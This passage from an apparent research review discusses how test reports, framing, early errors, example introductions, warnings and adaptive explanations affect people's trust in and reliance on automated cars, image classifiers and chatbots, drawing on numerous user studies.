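Feedback can serve the same purpose as a stated accuracy figure. In the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, it led participants to trust better aids more, even though they did not know how accurate the aids were. A stated figure should matter most where feedback is late or missing. For example, a soldier who holds fire may never learn whether the target was an enemy, and someone whose phone classes a mole as harmless may not find out for years whether that result was correct.

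### Test reports, brands and descriptions of how a system works

In an online study of 519 people, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, compared how a brand's reputation and a test report affect trust. Participants read about a car with conditional automation. The car's brand had a below-average, average or above-average reputation, and a one-page report of an imaginary test described the car's reliability as high or low. The researchers measured trust three times.

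The study used the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on simple cues such as who sent it. Both the test report and the brand influenced trust. The report had more influence on people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. A careful statement of reliability may therefore be least effective for the people who most need information beyond the brand.

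Nobody drove the car, so the study shows an effect on initial trust, not on reliance. The effects may also be small, because a comparison of two groups of about 260 people can usually detect a difference as small as a quarter of a standard deviation.

Other evidence on brands is mixed. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) cites an earlier study by Forster and others in which reliability information raised trust but brand reputation had no effect. In the paper's own survey, 206 Japanese drivers rated nine car brands and then imagined that each brand sold a fully automated (Level 5) car. Trust in the brand strongly predicted trust in the imaginary car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65, meaning the two shared about 43% of their variation.

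That figure probably exaggerates the influence a brand would have in a showroom. People rated the brand and the car one after the other on seven-point scales, so those who tend to give high marks would have rated both highly. They also had nothing to judge the car by except its maker and the definition of Level 5. Since no such car existed, the survey cannot show whether trust in the brand misled anyone, although a reputation for mechanical quality is weak evidence about software.

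Descriptions of how a system works pose a similar difficulty. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) includes an experiment by Jensen and others in which 163 people watched one of four videos about a hypothetical drone. One video gave a basic description, and the others added information about the drone's performance, its process (how it worked), or both. Performance information increased people's belief in the drone's ability. Process information increased their belief in both its ability and its integrity.

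Viewers can learn little about how often a drone succeeds from an explanation of how it works, unless they know enough engineering to judge the design. These viewers had no experience with drones, so a clear explanation of a poor drone might have impressed them just as much.

Khan and Buck also describe a game in which 147 people shared an image-classification task with an automated system over five rounds, choosing how many images to hand over. Their pay depended on the combined result. After each round, the system displayed a message that blamed its errors on itself, on its developers or on somebody else's algorithm. The system's performance affected both people's trust ratings and the number of images they handed over, while the wording of the blame affected only the ratings. Measuring trust by questionnaire alone would therefore have made the wording seem more important than it was.

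### The same reliability in different words

A manufacturer can describe the same system as likely to succeed or unlikely to fail. Psychologists call the effect of this wording a framing effect, and they usually find that people react more strongly to the negative version. Li and colleagues tested this in their 2025 simulator experiment, whose results on false alarms and missed hazards appeared earlier.

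Thirty people, nearly all students, rode down a foggy street towards a junction. The car reported whether it had detected a pedestrian and suggested braking or going straight on, and the person had seven seconds to press a key. Each ride began with five seconds of text about the system's chance of success or failure. For a system that was right 75% of the time, the positive version described "a relatively high chance of driving task success" and the negative version described a relatively low chance of failure. Before each new ride, the researchers said that the car now had a different system from a different supplier.

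The wording made no significant difference to trust, perceived reliability, reaction time or how often people followed the suggestion. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.56 after the negative text and 3.47 after the positive text (p = 0.092), so the small difference ran against the usual framing effect. Trust varied far more with the system's actual reliability:

| System's suggestions correct | Average trust (1 to 5) | People followed the suggestion | People made the right choice |
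|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 3.40 | 76% | 98% |
| 50% | 3.09 | 52% | 95% |

The fourth column suggests that people judged each suggestion by what they could see at the junction, though the third column alone could be read as people matching their reliance to the system's reliability. To be right 95% of the time with a system that is right half the time, they must have followed about 97% of its correct suggestions and only 7% of its wrong ones. Their reliance had excellent resolution, but because this came from seeing the junction for themselves, no wording about the system's general reliability could have improved it much.

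The experiment also doesn't show whether a description of reliability matters, because every participant read one and it always matched the system's real performance. The researchers only compared two ways of giving the same vague but accurate information, in a task where people hardly needed it.

### Early errors seen by experts and novices

People can use a system's errors as evidence only if they notice them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this with a simulated program that identified insects, spiders and related animals in photographs. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects. The rest were novices, most of them computing students.

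All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs. The program's label was right for 19 and wrong for 21, and coloured highlighting showed the parts of each photograph that supposedly explained the label. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half all the wrong ones. After every five photographs, all participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the program either way and greatly overestimated its accuracy. Among the experienced participants, those who saw the errors first reported much less trust on average than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared.

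The difference in average trust does not by itself show that first impressions biased anyone. Each group had seen different evidence for most of the session:

| Share of labels correct so far | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels first | 100% | 95% | 63% | 47.5% |
| Wrong labels first | 0% | 0% | 30% | 47.5% |

A person who simply counted correct labels would have rated the program far higher, on average, in the first order than in the second. The final ratings are better evidence because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. The experienced participants' estimates of the program's overall accuracy still depended on the order, but the effect of order on a longer trust questionnaire narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

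Their comments were consistent with this. Of the 28 experienced people who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only eight said their trust had risen. Eleven expressed strong distrust, and five said their trust had fallen even though the program was improving. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous".

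Calling that attitude irrational would be unfair, because the program was wrong more often than right and someone trained in entomology had little reason to use it. Distrust would have been a serious mistake only if the later run of correct labels reflected a real improvement in the program, and participants had no information about whether it did.

The highlighting may have misled the novices. An entomologist had drawn it to mark the features she would use to identify the animal, so it looked sensible even beside a wrong label. The instructions also advised people to consult it when they didn't recognise the animal. Because every group saw the highlighting, we can't tell how much of the novices' trust came from it and how much from their inability to spot mistakes.

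*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019) suggests that explanations can also mislead people who know more about a task. In the experiment, explanations changed the choices only of people who reported very little familiarity with the task, yet they led to automation bias (accepting a machine's answer too readily) among more familiar users. Both results could hold if explanations made familiar users accept more bad advice but about the same amount of advice overall. Measuring only how often people agree with an aid would not detect that change.

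Later research suggests that expertise matters less than the ability to notice errors, an explanation Nourani and colleagues had already raised. In experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, non-specialists judged coloured squares with an aid that started at chance level and became perfect. They too failed to gain trust in the aid. They could at least partly judge each answer for themselves. In a 2021 study, Nourani and others found that early cues can anchor how people later understand a system and how much they rely on it. But the driving experiment that placed hard swerves early or late in a third drive found no clear difference in how far trust fell. An early error seems most likely to leave a lasting impression when people recognise it and have no other experience of the system.

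Nourani and colleagues suggested that designers could start by showing users both correct and incorrect outputs, so that first impressions don't depend on which cases happen to come first. They also suggested explaining the errors to novices.

### Five introductions to a skin-lesion classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how much examples shown beforehand can affect trust in explainable AI (XAI), meaning systems that give reasons or evidence for their outputs. They recruited 418 UK adults, stratified by sex, age and region, to evaluate a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or as harmless moles.

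All participants learned about medical AI and the usual visual signs of melanoma, and received a plain description of the program's overall accuracy. Then came one of five introductions, chosen at random:

- no examples;
- two examples of confident predictions, which the researchers call positive examples;
- two examples of unconfident predictions, which they call negative examples;
- one example of each;
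- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, although the lesion was the same.

Each person then evaluated 15 cases. A panel showed the photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score and a coloured map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The reliability score measured how closely a case resembled those in the program's training data, so a low reliability score was a reason for caution even when the melanoma score looked decisive. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus. Before and after the cases, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

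The table gives each introduction's effect relative to the one without examples, in points out of 100. The case-by-case trust column combines trust and trustworthiness. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Introduction | Questionnaire after the cases | Case-by-case trust | Case-by-case accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | +3.6 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Negative examples | +5.4 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
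| One of each | +7.3* | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| One of each, plus limitations | +6.8* | +6.3* | +5.9* |

All the differences were positive. Even people who learned that rotating the picture could change the program's answer rated its predictions about six points higher than people who saw no examples. The differences on the questionnaire were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' general tendency to trust AI, their knowledge and other characteristics, but the differences in case-by-case ratings remained significant.

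This fits the experiments with drone videos and camouflaged soldiers, where learning more about a system, including why it might err, also raised trust. In some driving experiments, information about the system's limits lowered trust, perhaps because drivers had expected more of the car to begin with. People evaluating a skin-cancer app for the first time may already have doubts, and a frank account of its weaknesses may make its developers seem honest.

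The study is weaker evidence about limitations than it first appears, because the last introduction contained the examples as well as the limitations. The fair comparison is therefore with the group that saw one example of each kind. Compared with that group, the limitations added 1.9 points to case-by-case trust (p = 0.42) and 2.7 points to the accuracy estimates (p = 0.19), and neither difference is significant. Ventura and colleagues did establish that examples and limitations together raised the ratings compared with no examples.

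Their comparison of positive and negative examples, which found no difference, did not test the proposal to show users real errors, because the negative examples showed the program being unsure rather than wrong. The result also does not rule out a modest difference. Case-by-case trust was 1.5 points higher with negative examples than with positive ones, with a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

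Whether the higher ratings were more accurate depends on the benchmark. The researchers used six, including the program's accuracy on the cases each person saw and its recall, the share of melanomas it caught. Trust ratings after the introduction with limitations and after the one without examples differed in their distance from the benchmark on three of the six, and accuracy estimates differed on four. Ventura and colleagues call these differences inconsistent, so the result does not justify recommending the disclosure to improve calibration.

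### Whether the cases mattered more than the introduction

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction. They divided the cases into five sets of 15, each with a different mix of right and wrong predictions, and assigned one set to each participant. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far participants' trust ratings were from the benchmarks, and the introduction added about 3%. For the accuracy estimates, the figures were 33% and 3%.

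Much of that gap may come from how error is calculated. Suppose the program is right on nine of the 15 cases in one set (60%) and 11 of the 15 in another (73%), and everyone ignores the cases and estimates its accuracy at 70%. People given the first set would be off by ten points, and people given the second by three. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in error, even though nobody had noticed anything about the program's performance.

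The ratings themselves give a fairer comparison. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust, and the introduction added 5.4%. For accuracy estimates, the figures were 6.8% and 5.0%. The cases still explained slightly more on both measures. On the final questionnaire, the cases explained only 0.2% and the introduction added 2.4%, although adding the introduction did not significantly improve the model.

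Participants also had little chance to learn from experience because they were not told which lesions were melanomas. They had to guess whether each prediction was right from the photograph, the scores and a short lesson on skin cancer. Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did, which is unsurprising given that participants never saw the right answers. In their simplest analysis, trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the session, but the decline was no longer significant once the statistical model included the introductions.

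Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), as evidence that the accuracy people observe often influences their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they read about. That is plausible when people learn the outcomes, as Yang's participants did. The skin-lesion study could not compare the effects of stated and observed accuracy, because everyone received the same statement of accuracy and nobody learned the outcomes.

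All the measures were ratings, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a prediction, ignore it or see a doctor. The three case-by-case ratings were also so closely correlated (between 0.87 and 0.93) that people seem to have given much the same answer three times. It is unclear whether a six-point rise on such a scale would lead more people to skip an appointment after a reassuring result.

### When a stated number helps with a single case

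The skin-lesion program was good by ordinary standards. Given one melanoma and one harmless mole from its test data, it scored the melanoma higher about 95% of the time. But the researchers deliberately included odd cases in each set, such as confident errors and predictions whose scores disagreed with each other. An accurate figure for the program's performance on the test data could therefore have misled someone looking at one of these lesions.

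An overall accuracy is an average, but a user has to decide about one case. Suppose there are two possible answers, the user and the aid disagree, and their mistakes on cases like this one are unrelated. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the aid is the one who is right:

| User's own chance of being right | If the aid gets 84% of such cases right | If the aid gets 40% of such cases right |
|---|---|---|
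| 60% | 78% | 31% |
| 70% | 69% | 22% |
| 84% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 37% | 7% |

The invented aid in the first section was right on 84% of all cases but only 40% of the hard ones. A user who knows only the 84% figure and is 70% sure of their own answer will switch when the aid disagrees. Switching is wise on an easy case, but on a hard one the user gives up an answer with a 78% chance of being right for one with a 22% chance.

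The single accuracy figure is still useful to someone who cannot tell easy cases from hard ones, because it is the best available estimate of the aid's accuracy on any case from the same mix. It is also useful when it is far from the user's own accuracy. A novice who is right 55% of the time should generally defer to an aid with a stated accuracy of 95%, even if its true accuracy is 90%. The figure is least useful to users whose accuracy is close to the aid's, because whether they should defer depends on the details of the case.

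An accuracy figure can also mislead users if it measures the wrong thing. The fault alarm in the first section's example gives the right result in about 99% of checks, but when it sounds, a fault is present only about one time in eleven. An engineer responding to the alarm needs the second figure. Similarly, someone using a skin-cancer app needs to know how often a "melanoma" result is right for people like them, and how often a "harmless" result is wrong.

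Users also need to know roughly how likely they are to be right themselves, which a manufacturer can't tell them. Ventura and colleagues cite Ma and others (2023), who estimate how likely the person and the AI are each to be correct on a given case. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and others (2021) in which requiring people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance. Answering first at least makes people notice whether they have a view of their own.

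An introduction could prepare people to use information that comes later with each case. For the skin-lesion program, it might explain that predictions with a reliability score below 20 are right 60% of the time and those above 80 are right 95% of the time (both invented figures). An experimenter could give half the participants that explanation and the other half only the overall accuracy, then let everyone accept or reject each prediction. If the explanation worked, people who received it would reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones. A chatbot's general notice that it can make mistakes gives users neither an error rate nor the kinds of questions to be careful with.

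## Experiments with chatbots: warnings, expectations and advice on when to rely

A general-purpose chatbot's reliability is harder to describe than that of a skin-lesion classifier, which does only one job. Chatbots correct grammar, plan trips, explain test results and keep lonely people company, and their reliability differs from task to task. They run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible writing.

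An accurate average can mislead users when a chatbot's accuracy varies by task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) set a simulated assistant to be right on 90% of questions about pictures and 30% of grammar checks. With a chatbot like this, someone who asked four picture questions for every grammar check would get right answers 78% of the time. Someone who asked for four grammar checks for every picture question would get them 42% of the time, despite seeing the same notice about the chatbot's average accuracy.

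Users can't easily tell from a chatbot's answer whether it is wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that generative AI's failures are as fluent as its successes, whereas a broken link fails to load. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 604 people answered obscure two-choice questions with help from a fictitious chatbot. They agreed with it on about 71% of the questions it got right and 80% of those it got wrong. The difference wasn't significant, but people had trouble telling which answers were wrong.

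### A detailed warning about health answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual line that AI can make mistakes. They recruited 500 US adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards that each described a risk, gave a sample health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

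The four card groups read about either the risks of LLMs in general or risks specific to health, and two of the groups also read why the risks arise, for example because an LLM generates text by probability and often can't trace its sources. Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, before rating their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use one.

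The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Trust | Confidence about when to rely |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards vs the usual line | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) |
| Health-specific vs general cards | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| With vs without explanations of causes | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) |

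The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on the five-point scale. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. The effect of explaining causes was borderline, and the main test did not reach significance (p = 0.071).

Part of the overall drop may come from the procedure. Unlike the comparison group, people in the card groups rated how important each risk was and wrote down their thoughts. Spending several minutes studying bad answers, or guessing what the researchers wanted, might lower anyone's ratings. The comparison between health-specific and general cards is less open to this problem, because both groups did the same work and saw health conversations. Because every group received some kind of warning, the experiment can't show whether the usual warning line has any effect.

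On average, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that they would. Confidence was higher with the cards than without them only among people who knew more about LLMs, as measured by two quiz questions. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about LLMs trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to the levels of better-informed people.

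A fall in confidence is therefore not always a failure. A novice who feels less certain about when to rely on a chatbot may have learned that judging this is harder than they thought. Confidence is a poor target for a warning unless researchers also check whether confident people choose well. This experiment could not check that, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer.

The result for knowledge and confidence is fairly solid (p = 0.001), although it comes from an exploratory analysis with at least ten such tests. After a correction for that many tests, there would no longer be significant evidence that the cards lowered trust most among the least knowledgeable (p = 0.033) or that they lowered confidence among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking (p = 0.019).

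Participants' written comments suggest why the warnings did not help more people decide. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. The examples did make a familiar warning concrete. One person wrote that some responses had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Others misunderstood the examples, including one who took a privacy example to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

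People also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a conventional search engine for each of five tasks. The cards shifted preferences away from chatbots for medical questions (−0.29 standard deviations, p = 0.006) and for help with living with an impairment (−0.30, p = 0.008). The change was negligible for emotional companionship (−0.07, p = 0.60), where people preferred the chatbot whichever warning they had seen.

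The effect of warnings does not seem to depend only on whether people want facts or emotional support. The shift for therapeutic support was nearly as large as the one for medical questions (−0.25, p = 0.055), while advice on healthy living, which is mostly factual, showed little change (−0.11). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's company because it is immediate and non-judgemental. Someone who wants to talk late at night has little reason to switch to a search engine after learning that chatbots get facts wrong. A warning about using chatbots for company might need to address other harms, such as emotional dependence.

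### Telling people what a chatbot is

An introduction can also shape expectations by describing a chatbot's character. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had everyone talk to the same mental-health chatbot, but described it to some people as caring, to others as manipulative, and to the rest as having no motives. People who perceived a caring motive rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

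The comparison by perceived motive needs to be interpreted with care because not everyone believed what they had been told, and people inclined to see a chatbot as caring may rate it highly anyway. The ratings also could not show whether the description made trust more accurate, because there was no independent measure of how much the chatbot helped.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar kind of message and also measured what people did. They made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions. In a first study of 470 people, those who watched the companion video rated LLMs higher on mental capacities, such as having intentions, than everyone else did (2.76 against 2.40 on a seven-point scale). But they did not trust LLMs' answers more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video.

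In the second study, 604 people watched either one of the same three videos or none. Average agreement with the fictitious chatbot was between 74% and 77% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The videos changed people's beliefs about LLMs much more than their overall reliance.

The groups did differ in how often they accepted answers that contradicted themselves. Half of the chatbot's answers did this, for instance by saying that people could dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. Every group accepted fewer of these answers than of the consistent ones, and people who had watched the machine video accepted the fewest, at 57% against 62% across all groups. They still accepted 87% of the consistent answers, so the video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions without making them more suspicious in general.

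That could not have made participants' answers more accurate, although it looks like better resolution, because Chen and colleagues had arranged for contradictory chatbot answers to reach the right conclusion exactly as often as consistent ones. If contradictions do signal errors in ordinary use, the same habit would make people's answers more accurate there.

### Disclaimers and lessons tested on right and wrong answers

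In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) separately recorded how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

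One group received plain advice. A second received advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth received an argument that did not state the answer. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
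| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Only the disclaimer did not also reduce acceptance of right advice, which rose from 66% to 71%, although that rise could easily be chance. Bo and colleagues divided each group's acceptance rate for right advice by its rate for wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

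That result is encouraging but fragile, because it rests on two LSAT questions and was the best among 12 tests of the ratio. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 39% chance of at least one result that good. With the bean jars, the disclaimer made little difference to the ratio. Acceptance, defined as moving more than halfway towards the advice, fell from 80% to 74% for good advice and from 61% to 53% for bad advice. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups on either task.

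The disclaimer also appeared with every answer, so it wasn't purely an introduction. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed message to lose its effect as people get used to it, and think it may work best for new or occasional users.

A short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on wrong advice from ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year high-school students in Estonia either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones.

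The text did not significantly reduce that figure. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, it made students reject more of the accurate advice. A student who reads a general account of a chatbot's limits learns that some answers will be wrong but not which ones, and the only sure way to check the answer to a maths puzzle is to solve it. Students who became more doubtful but no better at checking would have had no way to doubt only the wrong answers.

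### How a successful warning can leave users worse off

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 100 questions. A warning lowers the share of right answers that a user accepts from 90% to 70%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 80% to 40%. When the user rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot right on 90 of 100** | | |
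| Right answers accepted | 81 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 4 |
| Questions the user works out alone | 11 | 33 |
| Of these, correct | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Total correct | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| **Chatbot right on 50 of 100** | | |
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Questions the user works out alone | 15 | 45 |
| Of these, correct | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Total correct | 52.5 | 57.5 |

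With the better chatbot, the warning halves the number of wrong answers the user accepts, from eight to four. It also leads the user to reject 18 more right answers, and the user then gets half of those questions wrong. Overall, the user gets seven fewer answers right. With the worse chatbot, the same change in behaviour leads the user to get five more right.

The ratio that Bo and colleagues used would rise from 1.13 to 1.75 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how often the chatbot is right. It is a fair measure of resolution, or whether people distinguish good advice from bad, but it can't show whether they are better off.

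In this example, the warning helps only if the chatbot is wrong on more than a third of questions. Bo, Chen, and Puppart and Aru all exceeded that threshold in their experiments by making about half the advice wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people probably meet fewer unreliable answers in real life. A warning that raised scores in such an experiment could lower them for someone using a chatbot that is usually right.

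Counting every error equally may also understate the warning's value. A person who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose could suffer far more than one who rejects good advice and rings a pharmacist. With the better chatbot, the warning stops users from accepting four wrong answers but adds 11 errors of their own. It is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does at least 2.75 times as much harm as a user's own error (11 ÷ 4). The warning is also more useful to people who have a reliable alternative. If users who rejected an answer turned to a source that was right 95% of the time, the warning would raise the total from 91.45 to 94.35.

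### Help at the moment of use

Information shown with a chatbot's answer can be specific to that answer, whereas an opening message has to cover every question a person might later ask. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made them rely more on the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Users can check an answer against its sources, but an explanation comes from the same model and can be just as fluent and mistaken as the answer.

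Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the help according to how much the user trusted the system at that moment. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they first answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

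Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried to push against both tendencies. When trust fell below 5, the AI added reasons to believe its prediction. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the prediction might be wrong. Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a real model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group:

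| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These figures cover only problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed. With the simulated AI, showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well than showing them selectively, and showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors' decisions less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking did not help.

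One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, but not to moments of high or low trust. If the adapted help changed people's trust, the high-trust moments in the two groups came from different kinds of people and problems. The groups were also small, and some people contributed more of these moments than others.

A more practical difficulty is that a real chatbot would have no direct measure of its user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, for example from the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, but none of their methods identified moments of high or low trust well. A chatbot could ask users directly, as in the experiment, but few people would put up with rating their trust after every message.

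The rule of adding doubts when trust is above 8 would also apply whether the system was nearly perfect or bad. A better rule would compare the user's trust with the system's ability on the question at hand, which requires an estimate of that ability. The experiment doesn't show that help during use works better than an introduction, because no group received an introduction designed to produce the same effect. Its advantage is that the doubts arrive when the user is most likely to need them, while a notice read on the first day reaches trusting and sceptical users alike.

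### Carrying trust from one task to the next

Both kinds of help need to account for the opinion people formed of the chatbot on their previous task. Biswas and colleagues measured this carryover with 240 people, who used one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. On each of ten trials per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

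People carried their expectations from one task to the next. If one person's final accuracy estimate on a task was ten points higher than another's, their first estimate on the next task was about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting 85% accuracy would therefore start travel planning with an estimate about 15 points higher than someone who finished the grammar checks expecting 35%. People who expected more accuracy also handed over more decisions, so good results on one task could lead to misplaced reliance in another.

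Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard. That is too strict, because success at one task is some evidence of general competence, especially when the same underlying model does both. An ideal user would carry over trust to the extent that performance on one task predicts performance on the other. In this experiment it predicted nothing useful, because each task had its own fixed accuracy, but participants had no way of knowing that.

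Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. To set that standard, the researchers had asked people in advance how their estimate would change after one right or wrong answer. These predictions inevitably contain random error, which makes people look less responsive than they are, so the true figure may be higher than half. Slow revision and carry-over still compound each other, because users start a new task with an expectation that comes partly from the last one, as anchoring would predict, and then take longer to correct it.

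Biswas and colleagues propose remedies that include separate reliability indicators for each kind of task and a few representative examples before a new one begins. Either would replace the single introduction with several short ones. These might be most useful to people who think they already understand AI well enough to do without them. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher began each task expecting more of the assistant, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' comparison group, people who did better on an objective quiz trusted chatbots less.

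## Evidence from everyday use: road studies, owner surveys and accident investigations

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign what participants are first told about a system, but participants seldom have much to lose. Drivers on a public road could be hurt, but researchers usually haven't controlled what those drivers heard beforehand, so a change in trust may come from the driving, from something they were told, or from the kind of person who volunteers. Surveys record what people believe about a system, which may differ from what they do with it. Accident investigators can work out in detail what contributed to a failure, but they study only failures, so their findings don't show how often the same information leads to harm.

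### What a first drive changes

Many people form an opinion of driver assistance before they have been in a car that has it. In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) studied 106 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on motorway, urban and rural roads, and tried two cars from a set of Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos. They rated how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations, on a scale from 1 to 5, before the session, straight after it and two weeks later.

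| Situation | Could the cars cope? | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance in average traffic | Yes | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car in front brakes hard | Yes | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Bend on a motorway | Not always | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | No | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer runs across the road | No | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

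Walker and colleagues' conclusion that people overestimated the cars until they drove them is true for bends, merging and deer, but people had underestimated the cars in the two situations the cars handled well. Trust rose significantly in those two situations and fell significantly in five others, including heavy rain and driving at night.

The ratings give a rough measure of resolution. Before the session, average trust was 1.0 point higher for the two situations in the table that the cars could manage than for the two they could not. The gap was 2.1 points afterwards and 2.0 two weeks later. Average trust across all 12 situations fell only from 3.29 to 3.10 over the session. A single question about trust in the car would have picked up this small fall but not the doubling in resolution.

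It is less clear that driving caused the improvement. The session began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside each driver to explain the car's functions and prompt people to use them. Walker and colleagues think that driving the car helped people draw better conclusions about situations they hadn't met, but nobody met a deer, so the drive gave them little evidence of how the car would respond to one. The expert or the presentation seems a more likely cause. By contrast, most drivers did feel the car stray on a tight bend, and trust fell most for that situation. A comparison group that heard the presentation but stayed out of the cars would have separated the effect of the presentation from that of the drive.

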